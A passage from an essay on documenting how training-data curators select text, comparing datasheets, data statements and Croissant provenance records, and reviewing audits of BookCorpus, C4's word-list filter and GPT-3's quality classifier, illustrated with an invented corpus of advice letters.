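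The curation rationale for the tweets is just as useful. The researchers collected search terms from feminist Facebook groups and added others by intuition. One term was the abbreviation of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show, and about 23% of the tweets were reactions to the show. Bender and Friedman point out that the search terms shaped which kinds of hate speech the collection contains, and so how far any study using it will generalise.

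Bender and Friedman collected comments on this first version at an online workshop in 2020. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) report in *Data Statements* that 38 practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets and wrote statements for them. The organisers then compared their revised form with the datasheet, question by question, to find gaps. They also found that people put general introductions in the curation rationale because it came first, so they moved it to third place, after a header and a summary.

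*A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) presents version 2 of the data statement schema, which has seven new elements. Two of them, preprocessing and limitations, matter for selection. Curators list their preprocessing steps in order, with software versions and the technical details of any filters. They also describe the problems they could not fully solve and what these mean for the dataset.

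Version 2 also turned an old appendix on provenance into a full element on source datasets. Curators link to the documentation and licence of each dataset they built on directly. If dataset C came from B and B came from A, the statement for C refers only to B. To find out what A's curators wanted, a reader has to follow the links, which may not lead to A if B's curators didn't write a statement.

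The most important change is in the curation rationale. For a dataset picked out of a larger collection, curators should specify "topics, keywords, or other filters used and the reasons for choosing each". This is what the datasheet lacks. For the invented corpus, an evasive answer might be "High-quality texts were selected to reflect the best of human moral thought", which is longer than the evasive answer in the datasheet and no more informative. A full answer would have to defend the guide:

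> We rated texts for honesty, compassion and a willingness to put obligations before one's own wishes. We chose the third because we think chatbots too often encourage people to do what they already want to do. Many thoughtful people would reject this standard. It favours letters that tell people to stay with their families, and we dropped many good letters that tell them to leave.

A full data statement lets readers who disagree with the selection criteria see exactly what they disagree with. Most readers, though, will probably see only the 60–100 word summary that accompanies a paper or a system. Bender and colleagues allot one sentence of that summary to the curation rationale, which can be as vague as "high-quality texts".

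The form describes the eight employees less well. Bender and Friedman distinguish annotators, who label data, from curators, who choose it. In the first version, they mention curators' demographics only as an example of what might go under "Other". Version 2's header has room for curators' names and affiliations, but not their backgrounds. The eight employees did both jobs, since they rated texts in order to choose them. A reader would expect a description of the raters if the company publishes the ratings, but if it publishes only the 50,000 texts, it can call the eight employees curators and give only their names.

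Even a willing team would struggle to describe the eight people usefully, because the suggested categories come from sociolinguistics, which studies how speech varies with traits such as age and class. Those categories are sensible for deciding who can recognise sarcasm in Lagos. For a judgement about filial duty, a reader might prefer to know whether any of the eight is religious or has looked after an ageing parent, but the suggested details include neither. Bender and colleagues also recommend giving ranges instead of exact figures when a group is small, to protect its members' privacy. This is right for a group of eight, but it means readers can learn less about the people making a value choice when there are fewer of them.

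McMillan-Major and colleagues found that an interview can make up for some of this. At their workshop, one participant put the form's questions to another who knew the dataset, and the answers had a more useful level of detail. An outsider who interviewed the eight employees would very likely ask why obligations should come first, a question that colleagues who share an assumption tend not to ask each other.

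They resist automation for much the same reason as Gebru and colleagues, and add that a form written for machines would be harder for people to read. Bender and Friedman had already worried about the opposite danger, that rigid rules might turn documentation into a chore. In another of their scenarios, a scientific association makes a strict standard compulsory in 2028, and researchers respond by building fewer datasets and reusing old ones, whose data statements they can copy.

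McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the third and current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They added distribution and maintenance and turned the form into a planning tool. They recommend drafting it before collecting any data, partly because people forget their reasons. If a program annotated the dataset, they ask curators to describe, as far as possible, the people behind the program's own training data. For the invented corpus, those are the people whose writing trained the language model that did the rating. The company is unlikely to know who they were. If it doesn't, it should say so, because they want authors to state explicitly what is unknown.

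GEM, a project for testing systems that generate text, has its own form with a more direct instruction: "Describe any criteria for data selection or filtering." The form also has a question about the reasons for the major choices. Together these take up two lines, so lack of space is not a good reason to omit them from other forms.

### Provenance records

A provenance record focuses on the data's history rather than its makers' intentions. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for this called PROV. It divides a history into entities (such as a dataset or a file), activities (such as a filtering run) and agents (the people or software responsible). Standard links connect these, so a program can trace any dataset back to its sources. For the invented corpus, the record would show that a rating run produced the 50,000 texts from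 the 1.2 million, and that the language model and the company's data team were responsible.

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets in a file that programs can read. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind it, built PROV into version 1.1. The history can cover a whole dataset, a file or a single record, so the company could trace just the aunt's letter back through the rating run to the scanned book. The file can also hold licence and consent terms in a standard code, which lets software check whether a planned use is allowed. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, and Common Crawl, the web archive, has adopted the new version.

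These numbers are high partly because people often don't have to write the files. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires properties such as the dataset's name, description, licence, creator, publication date and files, which a website that hosts datasets can infer from existing documentation. Gebru and colleagues would not count this as reflection, but seven hundred thousand thin records are more useful for some purposes than a few hundred thoughtful ones, for instance to a lawyer looking for every dataset under a certain licence.

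MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an optional extension, covers the harder questions. It adds 20 fields on responsible AI (RAI), including how people collected and annotated the data, the annotators' demographics, and known biases and limitations. The field for disagreement between annotators, including systematic disagreement between social groups, is better than anything in the datasheet. If the four employees with children had all scored the teacher's letter lower than the four without, the team would report it here.

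None of the 20 fields is for recording a threshold or the reasons for a selection. The closest is the preprocessing field, which MLCommons defines as the steps required to get the data into a state that a model can process, such as removing incomplete entries. This definition fits the deletion of fragments, but it makes filtering sound technically necessary. A model could have processed the teacher's letter, but the team removed it because of its content, and there is no field for removals of that kind.

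According to the dataset submission guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, hosting sites automatically fill in only the core Croissant fields, so researchers have to add the RAI fields themselves. The RAI fields were optional until this year. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submitted to the track must now include a minimal set of them.

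The conference also offers a tool for filling them in, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*. One section begins "Every dataset reflects choices" and then has authors set out where those choices make the dataset unsafe to use. This is good advice, but it concerns the consequences of a choice. The company could write that its corpus is unsuitable for training a model to advise people who want to leave home without explaining why.

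Large companies have developed a simpler scheme for their own needs. The Data & Trust Alliance is a consortium whose members include IBM, Pfizer and Nielsen. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it collected problems from 25 cases in its members' industries and reduced 53 possible standards to eight. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists what they cover:

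- the data's source
- its lineage, meaning what has happened to it over time
- legal rights
- privacy and protection
- when someone generated it
- the type of data
- its intended use
- restrictions on its use

Data & Trust Alliance's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* (2023) lists the standards' aims as regulatory compliance, freedom from bias and business value. These aims suit a company that is buying data and needs to know whether it can use the data without being sued, but that may not care much which moral outlook the data favours. The standards may soon be used more widely, since OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a committee to turn them into formal technical standards. Its supporters include Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat.

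In a provenance record, the evasive answer would be "High-quality texts were selected from licensed and public sources". A full one might read:

> We collected texts from 31 collections of public-domain books, 4 newspaper archives licensed for AI training until 2029, and the public pages of 112,000 blogs, for which we did not seek permission. On 3 March, we removed 800,000 texts with cleaning script 2.1. From 9 to 14 March, we rated 1,200,000 texts with the attached model version and guide. On 15 March, we kept the 50,000 texts with scores of 8.7 or more.

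An auditor could check every line of this answer, unlike the other two. It also shows that the company used 112,000 people's blogs without asking them, a value choice the earlier answers left out. But the reason for preferring one letter to the other is only in the attached guide, and the company could fill in every field without attaching it.

### Which choices come to light

The table scores each form on how well its questions cover the six items of a full record. A 2 means the form has a question directly about the item, a 1 means it has a question about only part of the item, and a 0 means it has no question about it. The scores are based only on the questions, not on curators' answers.

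| Item | Datasheet | Data statement (version 2) | Croissant with PROV and the RAI extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the rule and the pool | 1: the dataset's purpose | 2: goals, and the reason for each filter | 0: intended uses only |
| Reference examples or instructions | 1: description of the labelling | 1: link to the annotators' guidelines | 1: description of the annotation task |
| Scoring method | 2: procedure, validation and software | 2: filter details and software versions | 2: steps and tools |
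| Threshold and share removed | 1: larger set and sampling strategy | 1: technical details of filters | 1: steps taken |
| Who decided | 1: the team, and who collected the data | 2: curators' names, annotators' backgrounds | 1: a creator, which can be a company, and annotators' backgrounds |
| Effect on what was lost | 1: whether the sample represents the larger set | 1: known limitations | 1: known biases and limitations |
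| Total out of 12 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Another scorer could reasonably change several of these scores by a point, and adding them up assumes that all six items matter equally. The Data & Trust Alliance's eight standards would score lower than Croissant because they don't cover annotators or known biases. Still, it is fairly clear that all of the forms cover method well but only the data statement also covers reasons well.

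Each kind of document is good at revealing a different value choice. The datasheet's question about the larger set can reveal that a selection leans one way, even if the team never intended it to. A data statement can reveal whose idea of compassion the guide contains and why the team adopted it, provided that the team says who the curators were instead of just writing "curator". A provenance record shows whose permission the company thought it needed and which earlier curators' decisions it inherited. A company that wanted to be open would do best to combine all three, using a program to record the sources and steps and having people write the reasons.

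The cut-off is the choice most likely to escape scrutiny in all of these forms. The team stopped at 50,000 texts because of its budget, without weighing one kind of mistake against the other. With room for 80,000, the cut-off might have fallen to 8.4, and the teacher's letter would have been included. A decision about computing costs therefore settled whether the model would learn from both sides of the argument. The team could describe this step accurately in any of the forms without noticing that it was a moral decision.

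Asking the company for ten texts that narrowly passed its selection and ten that narrowly failed would also help a lot. People who know nothing about classifiers could read them and form a view of where the company set the cutoff.

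## What curators leave out, and why

Most published datasets come with far less documentation than any of these forms calls for, and many come with none. The largest count comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. A dataset there can have a dataset card, a page describing it under standard headings. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with anything on it, 6,578 had a blank card, and the rest had no card.

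### How complete the records are

The 7,433 documented datasets accounted for 95% of downloads, so users generally encounter better documentation than this suggests. Among the hundred most popular datasets, 86% had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good cards may attract users, or the makers of widely used datasets may get more requests for details, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

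Yang and colleagues measured completeness with a program that searched for each heading and checked for text beneath it, so a section containing only "High-quality texts were selected" would have passed. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) describes a stricter test, in which researchers read 321 cards from the same site and compared the content with what each heading calls for. About two-thirds of the cards had at least some of the right content in the sections on description and structure. Only 17% had it in the section on the dataset's creation, and 9% in the section on social impact, bias and limitations.

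Peer-reviewed datasets are better documented. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, drew on librarianship and archival studies to write an 18-item rubric. They refined it on 30 datasets from the conference's datasets track, then applied it to another 30. The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. The median fell from 78% for datasets published in 2021 to 61% for those from 2023, even though the conference had added requirements in the meantime.

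With ten datasets a year, that fall could easily be chance. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 papers from the same track and years. It found datasheets with 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023, which isn't much of a trend. These figures are probably underestimates, since some authors publish their datasheets elsewhere.

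Curators seem to document more when they are asked to. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 NeurIPS papers with papers in data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed how far the data would generalise and 58% discussed social concerns. In the journals, the figures were 8% and 12%. The NeurIPS checklist, which covers social impact, probably explains some of the gap, but the journals presumably also publish more datasets that have nothing to do with people.

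Documentation can omit even a dataset's licence, which is about the easiest fact to record because the dataset's makers either chose one or didn't. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, worked with legal experts to trace the licences of 1,858 datasets used in post-training. Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of them, GitHub for 72% and Papers with Code for 70%. The team reduced the share of unknown licences to about 30% by checking the original papers and repositories.

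The team also found that the three sites made licences look more permissive than they were in 16–29% of cases. This count includes some missing licences, because a dataset without one appears to put no limits on the user. The makers of 432 datasets had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face labelled 122 of these as open to commercial use and listed no licence for another 217. Many of the mistakes seem to have come from contributors who copied the licence of the accompanying code. Some of the 432 are debatable, since the team counted OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence.

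NeurIPS made Croissant files compulsory in 2025. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), 426 of the 497 papers accepted that year have a file that a program can retrieve. The rate was over 99% among the 425 papers whose dataset had a public address. Hosting sites generate these files, so the high rate is mainly a success for automation. In its review of the year, NeurIPS reports that few submissions used the responsible AI fields, which were still optional. It also surveyed 155 reviewers, 11% of whom had judged submissions without directly inspecting the datasets.

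### How often they cover selection

Most of these figures have little to do with selection. The best figures on selection come from Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin's *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study that first appeared in 2023. They took 25 of the most popular datasets from each of four websites and checked the download pages for information that a datasheet would contain. Of the 100 pages, 95 described earlier uses of the dataset, but only 39 described how its makers had sampled, cleaned or labelled it. Only two mentioned any other way of doing these things.

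A curator who mentions an alternative at least admits that there was a choice, so those two pages are the closest thing in these audits to a count of recorded reasons. Rondina and colleagues read only the download pages, though, and some curators may have given their reasons in a paper. The datasets were also mostly very unlike a pretraining corpus, since 76 of the 100 had a target variable, a specific quantity for a model to predict.

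Bhardwaj and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since 93% of their ratings for data collection, processing and annotation met the minimum standard. But they assessed research papers, and authors usually have to describe their methods to get published. The same papers did much worse on the rubric's higher standard. Wu and colleagues studied 238 papers, 136 of which reused existing data. They noticed that some of those 136 left out details about how people had chosen items by hand, but didn't count how many.

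Bhardwaj and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that data scientists tend to record their conclusions but not their reasons, which later users then cannot recover. For example, the invented company could publish its cut-off of 8.7 in every form without anyone learning that it stopped there because of its budget.

Hugging Face's dataset card template may make this worse. It shares the heading "Curation Rationale" with data statements, but Yang and colleagues say the template's section covers only the motivation for creating the dataset. A curator could fill it in carefully without mentioning any filters. When five people rated 150 of the cards, dataset descriptions averaged 2.92 out of 5 and accounts of preprocessing averaged 1.21.

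Some of these omissions may be due to the design of websites, because curators fill in what a page has a place for, and few pages have a place to explain why a threshold was chosen. Rondina and colleagues found summary statistics on every Kaggle page and on no Hugging Face page, because Kaggle provides a place for them. Conferences can influence documentation in the same way. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reviews conferences' documentation rules and concludes that the rules still concentrate on descriptive metadata, such as licences and dataset statistics.

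### What datasheets do to readers and writers

Better records would be of little use if nobody acted on them. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help people notice ethical problems. The 23 participants, eight of them students, all worked with machine learning. Each had about 25 minutes to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops while thinking aloud. They started with 171 photographs, 89% of them apparently of white people and 71% of men. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that a system trained on them would probably work badly for everyone else.

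Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of the participants, chosen at random. Seven of them raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. The difference is large, but the sample is so small that a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour would occur about 15% of the time even if the datasheet had no effect (one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups).

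The participants' comments are more informative than the totals. Ten of the 11 participants given a datasheet opened it, and most of that group's thinking about ethics happened while it was open. One participant read that the dataset's makers had deleted some images and said, "It might be nice if they said why it was deleted." The participant suspected that the deletions had introduced a bias and wanted to know which one. Another joked while reading several answers about privacy, but began to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them. The four participants who considered finding a different dataset all had a datasheet.

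Boyd wrote the datasheet, and it acknowledged that the photographs were unrepresentative, so the experiment tested an unusually candid document. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was in the news. Asking participants directly was simpler and worked even better than giving them a datasheet. Once Boyd had asked whether the task raised any ethical or legal issues, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one, including all 12 without a datasheet. The remaining participant had been given a datasheet but hadn't read it.

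The evidence about writing datasheets is less encouraging. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company in 2020. Between two interviews, they asked each person to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset from their recent work. The participants thought documentation was useful. One team had already created its own form after a model was built on data whose origin nobody had recorded.

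The participants cared more about whether they were allowed to use a dataset than whether they should. They didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, even though some covered consent, pay and demographic groups. They also found it hard to judge what a stranger would need to know, understandably, since 12 of the 14 had picked datasets that never left the company.

Several participants considered code the best documentation, and one called it "the source of truth". A script does record exactly which rule ran, while a separate description can go out of date. But a script doesn't record the reasons for a rule unless somebody adds them. The script for the invented corpus would contain the number 8.7 and a path to the guide, and a reader couldn't learn from either why obligations came first.

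Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They handed out the questions in a single 15-page document after most of the work on the datasets was done, whereas Gebru and colleagues want teams to read them before each stage. Heger and colleagues' study therefore shows what happens when documentation is an extra chore at the end, which is probably how many companies would do it, but not whether a team that read the questions early would choose its data differently.

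McMillan-Major and colleagues had better results, but everyone at their workshop had accepted an invitation to come and write a data statement. The workshop took six hours over three days, plus homework, and aimed for each team to leave with a solid draft. As evidence that the rival datasheet had caught on, they cite its paper's more than 1,000 citations and NeurIPS's recommendation of such forms. Citing that paper is much less work than writing a datasheet, so the 48–62% that Wu and colleagues found is a better measure of use. McMillan-Major and colleagues leave further study of the uptake of data statements to future work.

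### Choices a profession doesn't notice

Some omissions reflect what people in a field think is worth reporting. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) analysed 114 publications that introduced computer vision datasets, looking for the values their authors expressed and neglected. They concluded that the authors favoured efficiency over care, universality over context, work on models over work on data, and impartiality over positionality, which means being open about how the makers' own backgrounds and circumstances shape what they see.

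Authors rarely present these preferences as choices. A team that boasts of labelling a million images in a week has also decided to spend very little time on each one, but is unlikely to say so in its paper. This need not be an attempt to hide anything, since an engineer who believes that a good dataset has no point of view will see no reason to document whose views it reflects.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in the 30 datasets they assessed. All met the minimum standard for explaining their context and purpose, but none had a positionality statement. The test was strict, and a list of the authors' institutions did not count. Such a statement could be one of the most useful parts of the record for a collection of letters that someone considers wise, though it might not add much for a dataset of satellite images.

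Other choices go unrecorded because the people who make them don't do the labeling. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies where workers label images for clients. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up profoundly shaped the labels, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the workers' own views. Clients and managers imposed categories, workers applied them, and most people treated the result as a technical matter.

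In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied dataset documentation through 30 interviews and fieldwork at two data-processing companies. They found that discretionary decisions about image data mostly went unrecorded. According to a summary by Heger and colleagues, Miceli's team advised that documentation should reveal the unequal relationship between those who commission a dataset and those who label it.

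Suppose the invented company had hired an outside firm to rate its letters. One rater complains that following the guide will penalise anyone who tells a daughter to leave home, and her supervisor tells her to follow it because the client wrote it. A full and accurate data statement could include her age, her native language and a link to the guide, yet still mislead readers on the most important point. They might conclude that the selection reflected her views about family, when her supervisor had overruled them.

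### When the reasons don't fit into words

Better forms, and contracts that let workers record objections, could prevent many of these omissions, but they would not help much when curators can't fully explain their own judgement.

Suppose the woman whose father is going blind gets a third letter, from an old friend who points out that the woman has asked the same question four times and tells her to write again when she has bought her ticket. An experienced advice columnist thinks it is one of the best letters in the collection, and in this case she can explain why. The friend has noticed that the woman has already decided and is only looking for permission, so more sympathy would keep her stuck.

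The columnist can't turn her judgement of the letter into a rule. "Reward bluntness" would let in hundreds of cruel letters. "Reward bluntness between close friends who know what the other person really wants" would still require someone to recognise such friends from a page of text. The company's guide gives points for compassion and for putting obligations first, so the letter would score low. If her judgement is sound, the written criterion misstates what she knows, and a longer guide would probably misstate it too.

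The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that asking experts to explain themselves can also change what they do. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that demands for transparency make people hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the effect can be worse than deception. Experts often have reasons that only people with similar training can follow. If they must justify every decision to people without that training, they are under pressure to make only decisions they can justify to those people, and some of their expertise goes to waste.

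Nguyen's second argument is about communities, whose members may share reasons that make little sense to outsiders. A letter of condolence that teases the dead man might express affection perfectly well in the village where he lived, but a villager who had to defend it to strangers might write a blander one. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption. He concludes that we need both trust and transparency, that the two conflict, and that all we can do is compromise.

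His argument applies well to small, hand-picked sets of exemplary text. If the columnist knows she will have to defend to journalists each of the thousand letters she picks, she might well drop the friend's letter and keep one whose kindness is obvious. After a few hundred such decisions, most of the letters in the collection would be ones whose merits are easy to explain. A model trained on them would learn that good advice is gentle and balanced, and that people who give it never lose patience.

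For large filters, much of this loss happens whether or not the criteria are published. The invented company needed a guide that a language model could apply to 1.2 million texts, so anything its eight employees couldn't put into two pages had to come from the model's own understanding of words such as "compassion". Because they had already made their reasons explicit to filter at that scale, publishing the guide would lose little more of their expertise.

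Some filters learn from examples instead of following written instructions. OpenAI never had to define good writing for GPT-3's filter, because the classifier learned from reference texts. In principle, a classifier trained on the columnist's choices could pick up some of what she can't express, although one that only counts words would miss most of it. But outsiders would find it much harder to tell what the filter selects for. A curator may have to give up readable instructions and rely on examples to capture judgments that nobody can fully explain.

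Treating curators as experts is also a problem. A surgeon's skill shows in how patients fare, even if the surgeon can't describe it. No comparable record exists for choosing morally admirable letters, and eight employees who wrote a guide have no obvious claim to special insight. A wise editor might say "I can't explain it, but I know good writing when I see it," and so might an editor who throws out every letter written in dialect. That explanation wouldn't help an outsider tell them apart, even though they would probably choose quite different letters.

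So Nguyen's argument is a good reason not to treat a curator's stated reasons as complete, and not to forbid choices that the curator can't justify in general terms. It is a much weaker reason to keep the choices secret, because the columnist can show which letters she kept even if she has no general explanation for why she kept them.

### Publishing the decisions themselves

The most direct way to do this is to publish borderline cases, both accepted and rejected. Ten of each would show readers roughly where the company drew the line, but would be a poor test of whether the selection leans one way. Suppose that 30% of the letters just below the cut-off advise someone to leave home, compared with 10% of those just above it. In random samples of ten from each side, the accepted letters would include at least as many of this kind as the rejected ones about 19% of the time, and readers would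 miss the lean. With a hundred from each side, that would almost never happen. The samples also have to be random, because a company could otherwise choose cases that make its selection look good.

Borderline cases let readers see a tacit standard at work and disagree with it. They don't show which letters never entered the pool or which texts scored far below the line, and the friend's letter might well be in the second group. To show those low-scoring texts, the company would also need to publish a random sample of everything it rejected. Borderline cases also don't remove the pressure that worries Nguyen. A columnist who knows that strangers will read her rejected letters may still choose defensively, though she no longer has to invent a rule.

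Separate scores from each rater would also show where raters disagreed. If the columnist were one of eight raters and gave the friend's letter 9 while the other seven gave it 4, its average would be 4.6, about the same as that of a letter everyone found mediocre. Only the individual scores would show that one rater had seen, or imagined, something the rest had not. They would also show where the guide's wording had not settled how to score a letter. But assumptions that all eight raters share produce no disagreement, so perfectly consistent scores might come from a clear standard or from very similar raters.

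Information about the raters' backgrounds helps with that problem. If none of the eight has cared for an ageing parent, a reader has good reason to doubt their agreement about filial duty. This is only a reason for doubt, because backgrounds don't determine opinions and readers can easily stereotype. The work of Miceli and colleagues also suggests that the backgrounds of the people who chose the standard may matter more than those of the people who applied it.

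Archives offer a more complete example. An archive usually has a collection policy, which sets out in advance what it collects and for whom. When archivists consider a set of papers, they can also write an appraisal note explaining why they kept or declined it. Jo and Gebru want dataset makers to borrow such practices. *An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) treats language models' pretraining datasets as informal archives, because these datasets give people access to knowledge as well as shaping a model.

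Archivists usually appraise whole groups of records, not individual sheets, so their approach could be practical even for billions of web pages. The invented company drew on 31 book collections, four newspaper archives and a large set of blogs. It could write an appraisal note on each of the 36 sources in a week or two, then add notes on any sources it considered and turned down. These notes would record decisions about the pool that borderline cases don't show.

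Appraisal notes may also avoid some of the pressure that Nguyen describes. Archivists can write them for other archivists, who share their training, so they can record reasons that wouldn't persuade everyone. The public then has to trust the archivist who reads the notes as well as the one who wrote them, which is easier if the reader has no stake in the result. Archivists have their own professional training and codes of ethics, and data curation has no real equivalent. Archivists still have blind spots, and many archives hold extensive papers from governments and prominent families but very little from anyone who worked for them.

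If the set is small enough, a note can also cover a single text. The note for the friend's letter might read: "We kept this letter, although it scores badly on our guide and three of us would drop it. It sounds harsh, but we think the writer knows her friend well and is telling her what she needs to hear." A stranger could read the letter and decide whether that is true, but the note would not help anyone write a filter to find similar letters.

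## What tests of published filters revealed

A curator can write a note on one letter or on each of 36 sources, but not on each of the millions of pages that a filter drops. If the filter or the corpus is public, outsiders can compare the text before and after filtering, and several teams have done so since 2021. The makers could have found some of the results by inspecting their own files, but others came from experiments they had probably never thought of running.

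### A book collection that nobody had checked

Researchers in Toronto and at MIT assembled BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, in about 2014 to match scenes in films to passages in novels. Other developers later used it to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. Its makers described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent, who had no part in making it, wrote a datasheet for it in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They got the original files from the makers' website through a security flaw, which they then reported.

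The makers of BookCorpus counted 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones because 2,930 appeared more than once, a few of them five times. Ninety-eight files were empty, and 655 were shorter than the makers' stated minimum of 20,000 words. A sentence telling readers who hadn't bought the book to go back to the shop and buy it appeared 788 times. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books on Smashwords, the site they came from. The Smashwords figure is from 2021, so changes in what people publish may explain part of the gap.

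A datasheet filled in candidly would have revealed nearly all of this. The makers had published the number of romance novels, but readers couldn't tell that it was high without a figure for the whole site. The datasheet's question about the larger set calls for that comparison. Finding the duplicates took little more than comparing file names. But datasheets didn't exist in 2014, and a team that filled one in from memory would still have reported 11,038 books.

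Bandy and Vincent had less success with questions about the makers' decisions. They had to answer "unknown" when asked who collected the books, over what period, and whether anyone saved the raw data. The makers said they left out shorter books because these might be "noisier", but Bandy and Vincent suspect that the 20,000-word minimum came from a menu on Smashwords, which lets shoppers show only books "Over 20K words". If so, the makers chose the threshold because the shop offered it, much as the invented company chose its own to fit a budget. Outsiders can count the contents of a corpus years later, but they usually can't recover the reasons behind its selection criteria unless the makers wrote them down.

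### The pages that a word list deleted

Google researchers built C4, a web corpus, from a single batch of Common Crawl to train a model called T5. One of their cleaning rules deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built versions of the corpus with and without this rule and compared them.

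The rule removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up less than 8% of the pages but about 21% of the text, because they averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430. A long page is more likely to contain any given word, so a rule that deletes a whole page for one word disproportionately removes long, detailed writing.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The team also checked 22 kinds of reference to people's identity and found that the rule was most likely to delete pages mentioning sexual orientations. When the researchers read a sample of deleted pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about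 same-sex marriage.

The largest differences were between varieties of English. The team classified pages with a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race and ethnicity. The rule deleted 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The test may exaggerate this gap because the list includes a reclaimed form of a racial slur, and the same word could lead the model to classify a page as African American English and the rule to delete it. Deleting pages for that word is also one of the ways the rule excludes these writers.

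The Google researchers had published both the rule and the list, so their documentation was good by most standards. Anyone who saw the word "sex" on the list could have predicted that some pages on sexual health would disappear, but nobody could have worked out the 42% from reading it. Dodge and colleagues recommend that makers of web corpora describe the excluded text as well as the included text, and advise against using such lists at all.

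In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared the same list with six other filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. They matched names in the text to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and place of birth. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed by the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier point out that removing such material isn't necessarily bad.

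Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list had flagged 77% of the sentences in this set that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these percentages don't show what share of such sentences a corpus would lose. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. That figure probably makes the filters look worse than they are, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

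### What a quality score responds to

GPT-3's filter is harder to inspect than a word list because it learned what to favour from Wikipedia and other reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it favoured. They needed similar kinds of writing from many different places, so they collected 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools and matched each school to official data on its size and surroundings.

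Subject and style had large effects on scores. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and other features. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. An interview in which a school leaver advised younger students to drink lots of coffee and hand in their work scored 0.001, while a report on an advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

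Location and wealth mattered too. In a comparison of 968 schools, the average score rose by about one percentage point with each of the following, if the other factors stayed the same:

- a 14-point rise in the share of the county's people living in urban areas
- a 17-point rise in the share of local adults with a degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

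Together, the factors in the comparison explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, so a school's surroundings are a poor guide to its score. But small differences in score can matter under OpenAI's selection rule. The estimated gap between a wholly rural and a wholly urban county is about seven points. An article whose score rises by that much, from 0.20 to 0.27, becomes 43% more likely to be kept, although its chance is still below 1%.

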